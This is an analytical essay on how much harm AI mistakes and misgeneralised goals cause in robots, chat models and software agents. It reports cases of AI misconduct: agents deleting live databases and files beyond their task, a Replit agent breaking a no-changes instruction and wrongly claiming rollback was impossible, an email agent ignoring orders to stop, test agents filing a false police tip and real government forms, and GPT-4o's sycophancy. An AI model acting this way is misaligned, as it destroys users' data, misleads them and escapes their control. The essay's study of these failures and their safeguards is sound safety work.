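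These accidents still give some indication of the harm a robot's mistake can do. A kick does the same damage whether it comes from a script, a careless operator or a misgeneralised goal, and in each case it was over before anyone could press a stop button. A fence that keeps spectators out of the robot's reach is an inexpensive protection that works whatever causes the kick, but it is of little use for a robot whose job is to help a patient out of bed.

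### Tests of language models that direct robots

Entertainment robots and driverless cars do a narrow range of things. A language model that directs a robot also has to decide whether to do what someone asks. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested models in this role, and every model approved at least one command that could lead to serious harm. That is a demanding standard, because a model fails it whether it approves one harmful command in a thousand or half of them.

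A model can approve a harmful command without having a wrong goal. It may have learned to be helpful, as its developers trained it to, but be bad at recognising when it should refuse. The approval still matters because a robot can act on the command directly, whereas a person who reads a chat model's advice might refuse to follow it.

Many household hazards come from the situation rather than the request. A robot told to cook dinner may leave the stove on. IS-Bench, a benchmark for household tasks, contains 161 scenarios with 388 safety risks, or about 2.4 per scenario. If a model handled nine out of ten risks correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get through a typical scenario without a mistake only about 78% of the time (0.9^2.4). SAFEL, another framework, scores whether a model refuses dangerous commands separately from whether its plans are safe, which matters because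 a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

Newer models don't all have the same weakness. In *SayDo*, the rise in hazardous actions from chat to the simulated arm came only from models with downloadable weights. Anyone buying a robot should therefore ask for results from the specific model that will control it, tested in that role.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Accident reports leave out the trips on which nothing happened. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. By July 2025, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles. These are the company's own figures, but NPR notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

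Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers use crash rates, meaning crashes divided by distance driven. They are fair only if both groups drove on similar roads and both counts include the same kinds of crash. Serious injuries are easier to compare than minor damage because they tend to leave a police or hospital record, while people often don't report a dented bumper.

The result is the best evidence that a machine moving among people can keep irreversible harm rare, even without a human driver. A car in traffic is almost always within a few seconds of a possible serious injury, and neither a passenger nor a remote assistant could reliably prevent one in that time. But Waymo's cars do a single job in mapped areas, and one company owns and updates the whole fleet. A general-purpose household robot would have none of these advantages unless its maker arranged for them.

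An average crash rate also can't show whether a system has learned a wrong goal. Suppose human drivers have ten serious crashes per 100 million miles and a fleet has 91% fewer, or 0.9. If a wrong goal that matters only in some rare situation then adds one crash over the same distance, the fleet's rate rises to 1.9. That is still 81% below the human rate, even though the wrong goal causes more than half of the fleet's serious crashes.

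The school bus violations didn't affect the injury figures, because nobody was hurt. Finding this kind of error requires counting how often the cars met a stopped school bus and how many of those times they drove past it. Waymo said in 2025 that its November update had made the cars better than human drivers in that situation. This could be true even if the cars still made the mistake regularly, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

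## Whether a chat model's text leaves time for correction

A chat model's mistake usually takes longer to do harm than a driverless car's, because someone has to read the text, believe it and act on it. A car that moves off too early has passed the school bus before anyone can intervene. Suppose a chat model has learned to please its users, and a person with a bad headache asks late at night whether they can take a painkiller on top of a cold remedy. The model answers yes because that pleases the user, although a good answer would tell them to check whether both medicines contain the same drug. No harm has been done when the answer appears on the screen, and there are still several chances to prevent it.

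| Chance to correct | How it could work here | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | The person remembers a warning about mixing medicines | They trust the model, or it has repeated the claim until it sounds true |
| A second source | They read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist | They are in too much pain to bother, can't understand the leaflet, or no longer trust anyone else |
| A follow-up message | They name the cold remedy, and the model corrects itself | They have already taken the pill, or the model again tells them what they want to hear |
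| A changed model | The developer fixes the fault before they ask | Nobody has noticed the fault |

Together, these chances for correction stop less bad advice than they seem to, because the same people may miss all of them. Suppose that doubt, a second source and a follow-up message each stop half of all bad advice. If they worked independently, one piece in eight would get through. But a person who trusts the model completely doesn't doubt it, look anything up or ask again. If half of all readers are like that and the other half would catch the error through any one of the checks, each check still stops half of the bad advice, but all three together also stop only half.

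A user's doubt can also fade as a conversation continues. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), ChatGPT told a 53-year-old Californian that she was 42,000 years old. She already believed in past lives, but at first she thought this was crazy. ChatGPT kept repeating the claim and adding detail, and after a while it began to feel real to her. She says she never asked ChatGPT to play a role.

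### The update that made GPT-4o too agreeable

The clearest case of a chat model that learned to please people is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, and combines several reward signals to rate their responses. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward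 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed this partly because none of those required before release measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The model did well on the other automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings would naturally do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

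The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. So the first correction came about three days after the first users got the update, and the full rollback was complete after about five. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so at most that many used the faulty version.

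That is fast compared with the 89 days between Waymo's first affected software release and its first update for school buses. OpenAI still had the earlier version to go back to, and the fault showed up in ordinary conversations. A chat model that gave bad advice only in some rare situation could go uncorrected for much longer. The earlier version may also have been sycophantic, since people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while before the update.

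The rollback changed ChatGPT's later answers, but people had already read the earlier ones. If someone resigned on Saturday because of encouraging answers from ChatGPT, the restored model could at best help them write to their old boss on Tuesday. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a developer can correct a chat model. But OpenAI gave no figure for how many people acted on such advice, so the episode provides very little evidence of how much harm the faulty model did.

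It is also only partly an example of goal misgeneralisation, though this makes no practical difference to the person who resigned. The thumbs-up signal itself favoured agreeable answers, so the model had partly learned what OpenAI had mistakenly rewarded.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have filed lawsuits saying that conversations with chatbots contributed to a death, and some American states now make similar claims. Most of the evidence about serious harm from chat models comes from these lawsuits, in which each side selects what to quote.

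On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and helps people plan violence, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) also reports allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works.

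OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI also offered to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Florida had sued in June. Its attorney general had already begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which OpenAI denies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

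Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) points out that no court has established the states' allegations. Even a victory for the states might not settle whether ChatGPT caused harm. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that the suits concern how OpenAI marketed and designed ChatGPT. A court could therefore find that OpenAI misled consumers without deciding whether ChatGPT caused a particular death.

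| Case | Main allegation | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Family of a 14-year-old boy against Character.AI | A chatbot's design led to his suicide | A judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and the company later settled |
| Estate of an 83-year-old woman against OpenAI and Microsoft | ChatGPT fed her son's delusions before a murder-suicide | Suit filed in December 2025 |
| Father of Jonathan Gavalas against Google | Gemini sent his son on violent missions and then encouraged his suicide | Google argued for dismissal in July 2026 |
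| Eight states against OpenAI | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while it endangered users | Suits filed in October 2026 |
| Parents of a 13-year-old girl against Google | Gemini deepened her distress and helped her prepare for suicide | Suit filed in November 2026 |

None of these steps established that a chatbot caused a death. The ruling in the boy's case, described in Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), only allowed the family to pursue most of its claims. The later settlement, mentioned in *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide*, ended the dispute without a verdict on the facts.

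Causation is hard to prove because many of these people were already in distress, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the chatbot. In another case about the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT. That argument may matter to a court, but it matters less to someone judging a deployment, who should expect some users to be young or unwell and to use the product in ways its maker forbids.

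Unlike the readers in the other cases, who had a chance to doubt the text, the woman in the murder-suicide may never have seen it. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that OpenAI expressed sorrow and said it was working on safety improvements.

The girl's case is the best example of text leaving other people time to step in. NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* says her conversations turned to her own troubles in December 2025 and allegedly to suicide over the next two months. Her school's monitoring software didn't flag the chats, but it did flag a document she had written. The alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The counsellor passed it on, and the girl's parents intervened in time. Google says it is reviewing the allegations and that it designs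 its systems to direct young people to help. If the complaint is accurate, people had weeks to help her, but the warning reached her parents largely by luck.

### The man who drove to Miami

People who think a robot's mistakes are worse often cite the case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida. His father's complaint alleges that Google's Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, was his wife and needed a body. On 29 September 2025, it allegedly sent him to a site near Miami airport to stop a truck carrying a humanoid robot, and told him to stage an accident that would leave no witnesses. He went there with knives, but no truck came and he drove home. He killed himself three days later, allegedly with Gemini's encouragement.

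Google disputes this account. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, the company says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, though it concedes that its models aren't perfect. Google has also described the conversations as a long fantasy role play. According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argues that the words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model can't be the basis for such a claim and that the First Amendment protects them.

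According to the accounts, there was time to correct the user's beliefs, but each chance failed. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that he had doubts and asked Gemini in August whether their conversation was role play. Gemini allegedly said no and treated the question as a symptom. It also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign asset, which would have made his father useless as a second source.

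He checked some of what Gemini told him by going to the addresses it gave. In *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, Jargon (2026) quotes the family's lawyer as saying that the addresses were real and that this strengthened the man's belief. A real building near the airport looks like confirmation to someone who already half believes the story, even though it doesn't prove that a machine is conscious.

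Follow-up messages didn't work either. Jargon, who saw transcripts, reports that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, but the story resumed. NDTV's *Google's AI chatbot Gemini involved in a tragic suicide case* counts at least 12 attempts by Gemini to intervene, and more than 1,000 messages in a single day. He repeatedly steered the conversation back to the fiction. According to the complaint, his messages also set off 38 internal flags at Google for sensitive content, and nobody restricted his account. If that is right, Google had weeks to act.

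### How much protection a human intermediary gives

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that the man in the Miami case gave up waiting and went home, but that if the model had controlled a robot, there would have been no such person between its decision and the action.

The case is weaker support for this than it seems. By the family's account, he didn't refuse. Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit* quotes the complaint's claim that the only thing that prevented the attack "was that no truck appeared". Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, reports that Gemini itself allegedly called off the mission when the man told it about the missing truck. A robot sent to the same place would have found no truck either. The family's lawyers have a reason to stress how close he came to violence, and nobody can know what he would have done if a truck had arrived. Unlike a robot, he might have lost his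 nerve at the sight of a driver.

The general argument is stronger than this example. If *L* is the harm done when somebody follows a piece of bad advice, and *q* is the chance that the reader follows it, then the expected harm from the advice is *qL*. A robot that has decided on the same act and is able to do it causes harm close to *L*. Most people who got instructions to ambush a truck would ignore them. If only one reader in a thousand would follow them, the need for a person to act cuts the expected harm by a factor of a thousand. This protection doesn't show up in lawsuits, because people who ignore the advice have nothing to sue over.

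But *q* varies widely between readers and requests. It may be tiny for an ambush and fairly high for a second painkiller, which takes no effort and seems harmless. It can also depend on what is wrong with the model. A model that has learned to please people writes what they are inclined to believe, so the same flaw that makes its advice bad also makes readers less likely to doubt it. *L* can differ too, since a person can do things a tidying robot can't, such as drive a car or sign away their savings.

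Defenders of the reply also point to scale. If one in a million of a billion users acts on harmful advice in a given week, that is a thousand people. This is a good reason to worry about the total harm from chat models, but the original claim is about the harm from each misgeneralised action. Nobody knows the real share of users who act on harmful advice, either. The lawsuits involve some people who were allegedly harmed, but they don't show how many others got similar answers and ignored them.

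A chat model's text usually leaves time to correct a mistake, but not always, so in this respect chat models differ from robots only in degree. The chance of correction depends heavily on who reads the text. If a chat model gives a pharmacist the wrong dose for a drug, the pharmacist will probably notice, and can check reference books or ask colleagues. A lonely person who has talked to the same model every night for a month may have nobody else to ask. If the model can also act through tools, its mistake may cause harm without anyone being persuaded by the text.

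## What software agents have done that could not be undone

When a software agent chooses the wrong command for freeing up disk space, it runs the command straight away, whereas a chat model's mistake does no harm until someone runs the command. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that agents work with less human oversight than chatbots, so they have more room to misread what a user wants and act on the misreading.

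The reply to the claim about robots builds on this difference:

1. An agent's output takes effect without anyone having to read it, believe it or carry it out.
2. Nobody can undo some of these effects, such as deleting the only copy of a file, disclosing a secret, making a payment or sending a message.
3. An agent can do these things in seconds, and people who approve its requests miss many of the dangerous ones.
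4. So what makes a mistake costly is the ability to act, and a body is only one way of acting.

Many everyday business tools have effects that can't be undone. tianpan.co's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) gives the example of a refund, which passes through a payment processor and clears against the company's bank account. An alert that wakes a director at 11 p.m. can't be taken back either. If an agent overwrites a field in a customer database, someone who knows the old value can retype it, but other systems may already have used the new one to assign sales territories and produce statistics.

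### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, to do that, and it found one stored on the computer.

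In a post copied on Readwise, Crane writes that PocketOS created the token for routine work on internet domains and would never have stored it if anyone had known it could delete live data. Railway offers tokens that work only within one project, or one environment within it. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that this token instead gave access to everything in the customer's account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

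A single call then deleted the volume. People who delete a volume through Railway's website have 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older programming interface the agent used deleted it immediately, without confirmation. The backups Crane knew about were on the same volume. The newest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old.

Rental companies lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect a car. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't confirm whether it could recover the data, according to *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the blog gu-log's retelling of Crane's post.

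Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the restoration as apparently complete. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, but this probably describes the situation before Railway's recovery, since the gap matches the age of the newest backup Crane had found. Railway has an interest in reporting a full recovery, but Crane had already criticised the company in public and could have contradicted it.

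Railway keeps its own copies of customer data at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. So the data probably wasn't lost for good, but the rental companies couldn't get back the hours they spent reconstructing bookings by hand.

The agent later wrote that it had made assumptions without checking them and hadn't understood what the deletion would affect. This suggests a false belief, although a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence. It is also possible that the agent had learned the goal "finish the task" rather than "finish the task without destroying anything the user needs", since both lead to the same behaviour in a training environment where nothing valuable can be lost. To test this, someone could repeat the task in a sandbox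 and tell the agent that the volume holds live data. If it still deleted the volume, a false belief couldn't be the whole explanation. Without that test, the simplest account is a false belief combined with far too much access.

### When nobody knows whether a loss is permanent

The PocketOS deletion looked irreversible on 25 April but turned out within days to be recoverable. Crane didn't know that Railway had off-site copies, and Railway took more than a day to establish that it could restore the data, so anyone classifying the deletion beforehand as reversible or irreversible would have been guessing.

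Something similar had happened in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database that the investor Jason Lemkin was using for a project. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. A false belief explains the agent's claim about the rollback better than it explains the deletion, which broke an explicit instruction. The agent may have lost track of that instruction or given more weight to finishing its work. It also had too much access, since it could change the live database while still developing the program.

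A reported deletion may not have happened. In May 2026, danniel-porto reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased a database while investigating a crash. The agent had only proposed the deletion, and Railway had never applied it. Railway's automated reply said that the screenshots showed the changes as "discarded". In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, however, johanstivenrengifo describes asking the agent to analyse a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and its disk, including about 400 MB of backups. The customer later marked the thread as solved without explaining how, so it is unclear whether the data was recovered.

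Recovery can also be harder than people expect, because deletions that look almost identical to the owner of the data may not be covered by the same safeguards. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, a children's science education business, asked for the same rescue that PocketOS got. A command run inside the business's database had deleted its contents. Someone replied on the forum that the two scenarios were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway has safeguards for that.

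An operator should classify an action as reversible only if someone has established beforehand that it can be undone. If nobody has tried restoring the backup, it is safer to treat deleting the data as irreversible, even though the hosting company may turn out to have a copy.

### The agent that deleted 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The press accounts are based on the Reddit post, which has since disappeared.

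The developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went well. The last required a fresh test copy of the project, so the agent set out to delete the old one. As TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains, the old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live files.

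The agent wrote its own script for the deletion. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, but the safeguard didn't work on junctions, a similar kind of pointer that Windows treats differently. The script deleted the 7,332 files in the test copy, as intended, and then the live files.

The safeguard is good evidence that the agent was trying to protect the live files, because an agent without that goal would have had little reason to write it. The agent seems to have been wrong about how Windows works, which makes this a capability failure caused by a false belief. It also had more access than it needed. If it had run under a user account with no right to change the live files, the same script would have failed harmlessly.

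The script destroyed the local Git history as well. A list of 7,221 file paths survived without the files' contents. Claude Code has an undo function, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands. The developer had no remote copy. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, so some of the files may have been recoverable.

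Watching the agent would have helped only a little. The script removed 55,550 files at about 540 a second. If someone had stopped it after ten seconds, it would already have removed about 5,400 files, though some of those would have come from the old test copy.

In another case, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). The article mentions a variable collision, which again sounds like a technical error.

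### The television season

The best-known loss of October 2026 may not have involved an agent. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*.

TV4, the broadcaster, changed its account of the deletion during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. It first cited a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that an AI agent had not acted independently, which left open whether someone had been using one. That afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and no AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026)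 reports that conclusion as TV4's denial, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

Both sides agree that the edit is gone and that the backup failed. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work. The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. The new edit may be as good as the old one, but Mastiff won't get the working time back.

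The case is poor evidence about agents because the cause is disputed, but it is better evidence about backups, since the loss would have been the same whoever deleted the files.

### Messages that agents should not have sent

Restoring a backup doesn't retract a message that someone has already received. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic discovered the incident in late September and told the police in October. The police can now disregard the tip, but they can't recover any time an investigator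 spent on it.

Sometimes the recipient's checks prevent the harm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which didn't process them because they were all incomplete. A more capable agent might have completed them.

Another of Anthropic's tests is the best candidate for a wrong goal. Researchers asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version didn't open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* says this happened several times in the same evaluation. As with the coin in CoinRun, two different goals usually lead to the same behaviour. "Complete the practice form" and "get this form submitted"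 call for the same actions as long as the practice form is available. When it wasn't, the model competently did the second. This may reflect a wrong goal, or the model may have believed that the real website was part of the test. Running the test again with a clear statement that the website was real would help to tell these explanations apart.

An agent can also work well in a trial and fail in use. Channel 24's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the assistant OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it worked correctly. On her main account it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, and continued when she told it to stop. Archived emails are easy to recover and mail services often keep deleted ones for a while, so the permanent loss may have been small, but the agent's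 failure to stop when told is more worrying than the deletions.

| Case | What was lost for good | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Little data, since the rollback worked | Too much access, and a broken instruction that nobody has fully explained |
| OpenClaw mailbox, February 2026 | Unclear, possibly little | Unclear, but the agent ignored orders to stop |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Hours of work and some bookings' smooth handling, but apparently no data | False belief and too much access |
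| False police tip, July 2026 | Any police time spent on it | Unclear, with instructions that left a gap |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Possibly most of the files and their history | False belief about Windows folders |
| Television edit, October 2026 | The edit and hundreds of days of work | Human error according to TV4, an agent according to anonymous sources |
| Practice government form, disclosed October 2026 | Depends on what the recipient did with the form | Possibly a wrong goal |

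Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and the television story shows how easily a disputed case could end up in such a count. The list is most useful for finding accounts by the people who lost the data or the companies that hosted it. Even if all 188 cases were confirmed, we couldn't calculate how often agents cause damage without knowing how many tasks they completed safely.

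### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and found that about 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible. It gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified each call by reading it with its context, including the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, and could answer that something couldn't be inferred. Anthropic's researchers checked the method against internal data where they could, but privacy rules barred them from inspecting customers' data directly. They also couldn't tell real actions from tests.

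Waghmare and Sufi classed 21.5% of tools as irreversible, but agents may rarely use those tools, so the figure is compatible with theirs.

If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly and independently, about 55% of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so most coding tasks would have none and some other tasks would have many.

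The figure also doesn't measure mistakes, since most of the 8,000 calls may have been emails that someone wanted to send. It gives every call the same weight. Suppose 7,999 of them go wrong at a cost of £1 each and the last destroys a database worth £1 million. That one call causes over 99% of the loss, but removing it from the sample wouldn't visibly change the 0.8%.

Judging calls one at a time can miss the worst cases. A command to remove an old test folder can look harmless even when the folder leads to 48,000 live files. The sample also overrepresents jobs with many steps, and nearly half of it is software engineering. An agent that makes one payment a day hardly appears in it, even if the payment is large.

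### How well the reply holds up

Software agents have deleted live data and sent messages they shouldn't have, all without moving a machine. They can also affect things further away than most robots can. The token at PocketOS gave access to every project in the account, so a few more calls could have deleted the other projects too. An industrial arm with a reach of 1.3 metres can break only what is within that distance.

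The best objection is that ordinary backups would have prevented most of the permanent losses. A company that backs up its database every night loses, on average, half a day of changes when the database is deleted. If one restoration in twenty fails, the backup cuts the chance of losing everything from 100% to 5%. Backups can't undo physical injuries, but none of the agent cases above involved a reported injury. The robot at the museum in Xiangyang, by contrast, knocked out four of a child's teeth.

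Backups protect against a wrong goal only if the agent can't reach them. An agent that has learned to make storage look tidy might treat old backups as clutter, since they duplicate other files. Railway now delays the deletion of backups and gives its programming interface the same 48-hour grace period as its website. These changes would have protected PocketOS whether the agent had a wrong goal or a false belief.

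The public record probably makes losses from agents look easier to prevent than they are, because the cases that reach the news tend to be ones where backups help. A deleted database is obvious within minutes because the business stops working, but a leaked document or a wrong payment, which a backup can't reverse, can go unnoticed for months. The false police tip took more than two months to come to light.

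Few of these cases show a diverged goal. The practice form is the only one that a wrong goal explains better than a mistake about the facts, and even there a false belief could explain it. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how often misgeneralised goals cause losses, though they give an idea of how large such losses can be.

### When software operates laboratory equipment

In one of the riskier groups of actions in Anthropic's sample, agents move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. On a scale from 1 to 10, this group scored 4.8 for risk, higher than retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). It scored only 2.9 for autonomy, so the agents seemed mostly to follow explicit instructions. Some or all of the actions may have been simulated.

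Suppose an agent manages a laboratory's stock list and can also send commands to a robotic arm. The list wrongly shows a wet shelf as dry, and the agent orders the arm to put an open container of sodium there. Sodium reacts violently with water, so this could start a fire. Although the agent edits the list and moves the arm through similar tool calls, technicians can restore last night's copy of the list in minutes but can't undo fire damage.

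The mistake at PocketOS could also happen in laboratories. They often rehearse a procedure in a simulator, which may accept the same commands as the real robot arm. An agent that mistakes the real arm for the simulator might try a risky movement to see what happens. That would be sensible in a simulator, so the agent could do this even if its goal were exactly what its developers intended.

Calling a system a software agent because it has no body understates what it can do when it controls a robot arm. The possible harm depends on the equipment its commands reach, and a new access token can suddenly change that. Protections therefore have to cover both the software and the equipment. A fixed limit on the arm can stop it from carrying sodium to any shelf near a sink, whatever the stock list shows. Separate tokens for the arm and the simulator can ensure that the real arm rejects commands meant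 for the simulator. Telling the agent to check which one it is controlling is a weaker protection, because it may already be wrong about that.

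## How to estimate the loss before a wrong goal is corrected

Even with a fixed limit on what a robot arm can do, a model with a wrong goal will keep causing any harm the limit doesn't prevent until someone installs a corrected version. The total harm depends on how severe each harmful action is, how often the system takes one and how long the correction takes.

### When retraining can keep up

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a deployment low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of its decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If conditions change and the system starts pursuing a wrong goal, developers add the new cases to its training, and the errors in the meantime do little harm.

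Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. The most that one decision can cost is ρ. The retraining delay, k, is the number of decisions the system makes between an error and the deployment of a corrected version. T is the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always pursues the intended goal, within

O(ρk√T)

where O means "up to a constant factor". Dividing by T gives an average loss of about ρk/√T per decision, so making four times as many decisions halves the average. Suppose that ρ is £1, k is 100 and the constant factor is 1.

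| Decisions (T) | Bound on the total loss | Bound on the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £10,000 | £1 |
| 1 million | £100,000 | 10p |
| 100 million | £1 million | 1p |

The bound in the first row is no use, because 10,000 decisions that cost at most £1 each can't cost more than £10,000 in total. In general, the bound is useful only when T is larger than k².

The loss from a decision includes its permanent effects. Christiano measures it by supposing that the system makes the decision and then behaves as intended ever after. By this measure, the loss is only the price of a mug if a robot breaks one, but it includes the whole house if the robot burns one down, however well it behaves afterwards. If ρk is comparable to the value of everything at stake, the bound is uninformative, because the system can lose everything before the first correction arrives. This is true even when k is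 1 for a robot that could burn down its owner's only house.

Because k counts decisions, not days, a popular system can have a very large k even if its developer corrects it quickly. A chat model that gives a billion answers a day and takes four days to correct has a k of 4 billion, and would have to run for about 44 million years before T exceeded k². A fleet of 10,000 robots that each make 500 decisions a day and take two weeks to correct has a k of only 70 million. The bound allows for every decision during the delay being as bad as possible, but most answers to most questions are harmless whatever the model's goal, so a large k doesn't mean that the chat model will do great harm.

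The argument behind the bound has two weak points. The √T comes from a guarantee for convex training problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano gives reasons to expect a similar result there but no proof. The argument also assumes that developers can score each decision by its true value. If a reviewer sees a tidy bedroom and never hears about the missing pills, retraining rewards the wrong goal.

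Christiano also warns that AI systems could do enormous damage if people couldn't understand the steps they took, even if every large change had to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Suppose an agent looks after a charity's records and merges a few apparent duplicates a day. Each merge looks sensible to the person who checks it, but after three years the charity no longer knows who its donors are. A small ρ gives people time to correct a system, but they also have to be able to recognise its bad decisions.

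### Heaven or Hell

If one decision can do severe, permanent damage, a system can't safely learn by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which.

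No learning method can guarantee a good result here. Whatever rule the agent follows, it would do badly if the two outcomes were swapped, and tossing a coin sends it to Hell half the time. A cleverer agent does no better, because it can't get the information it needs until it has acted.

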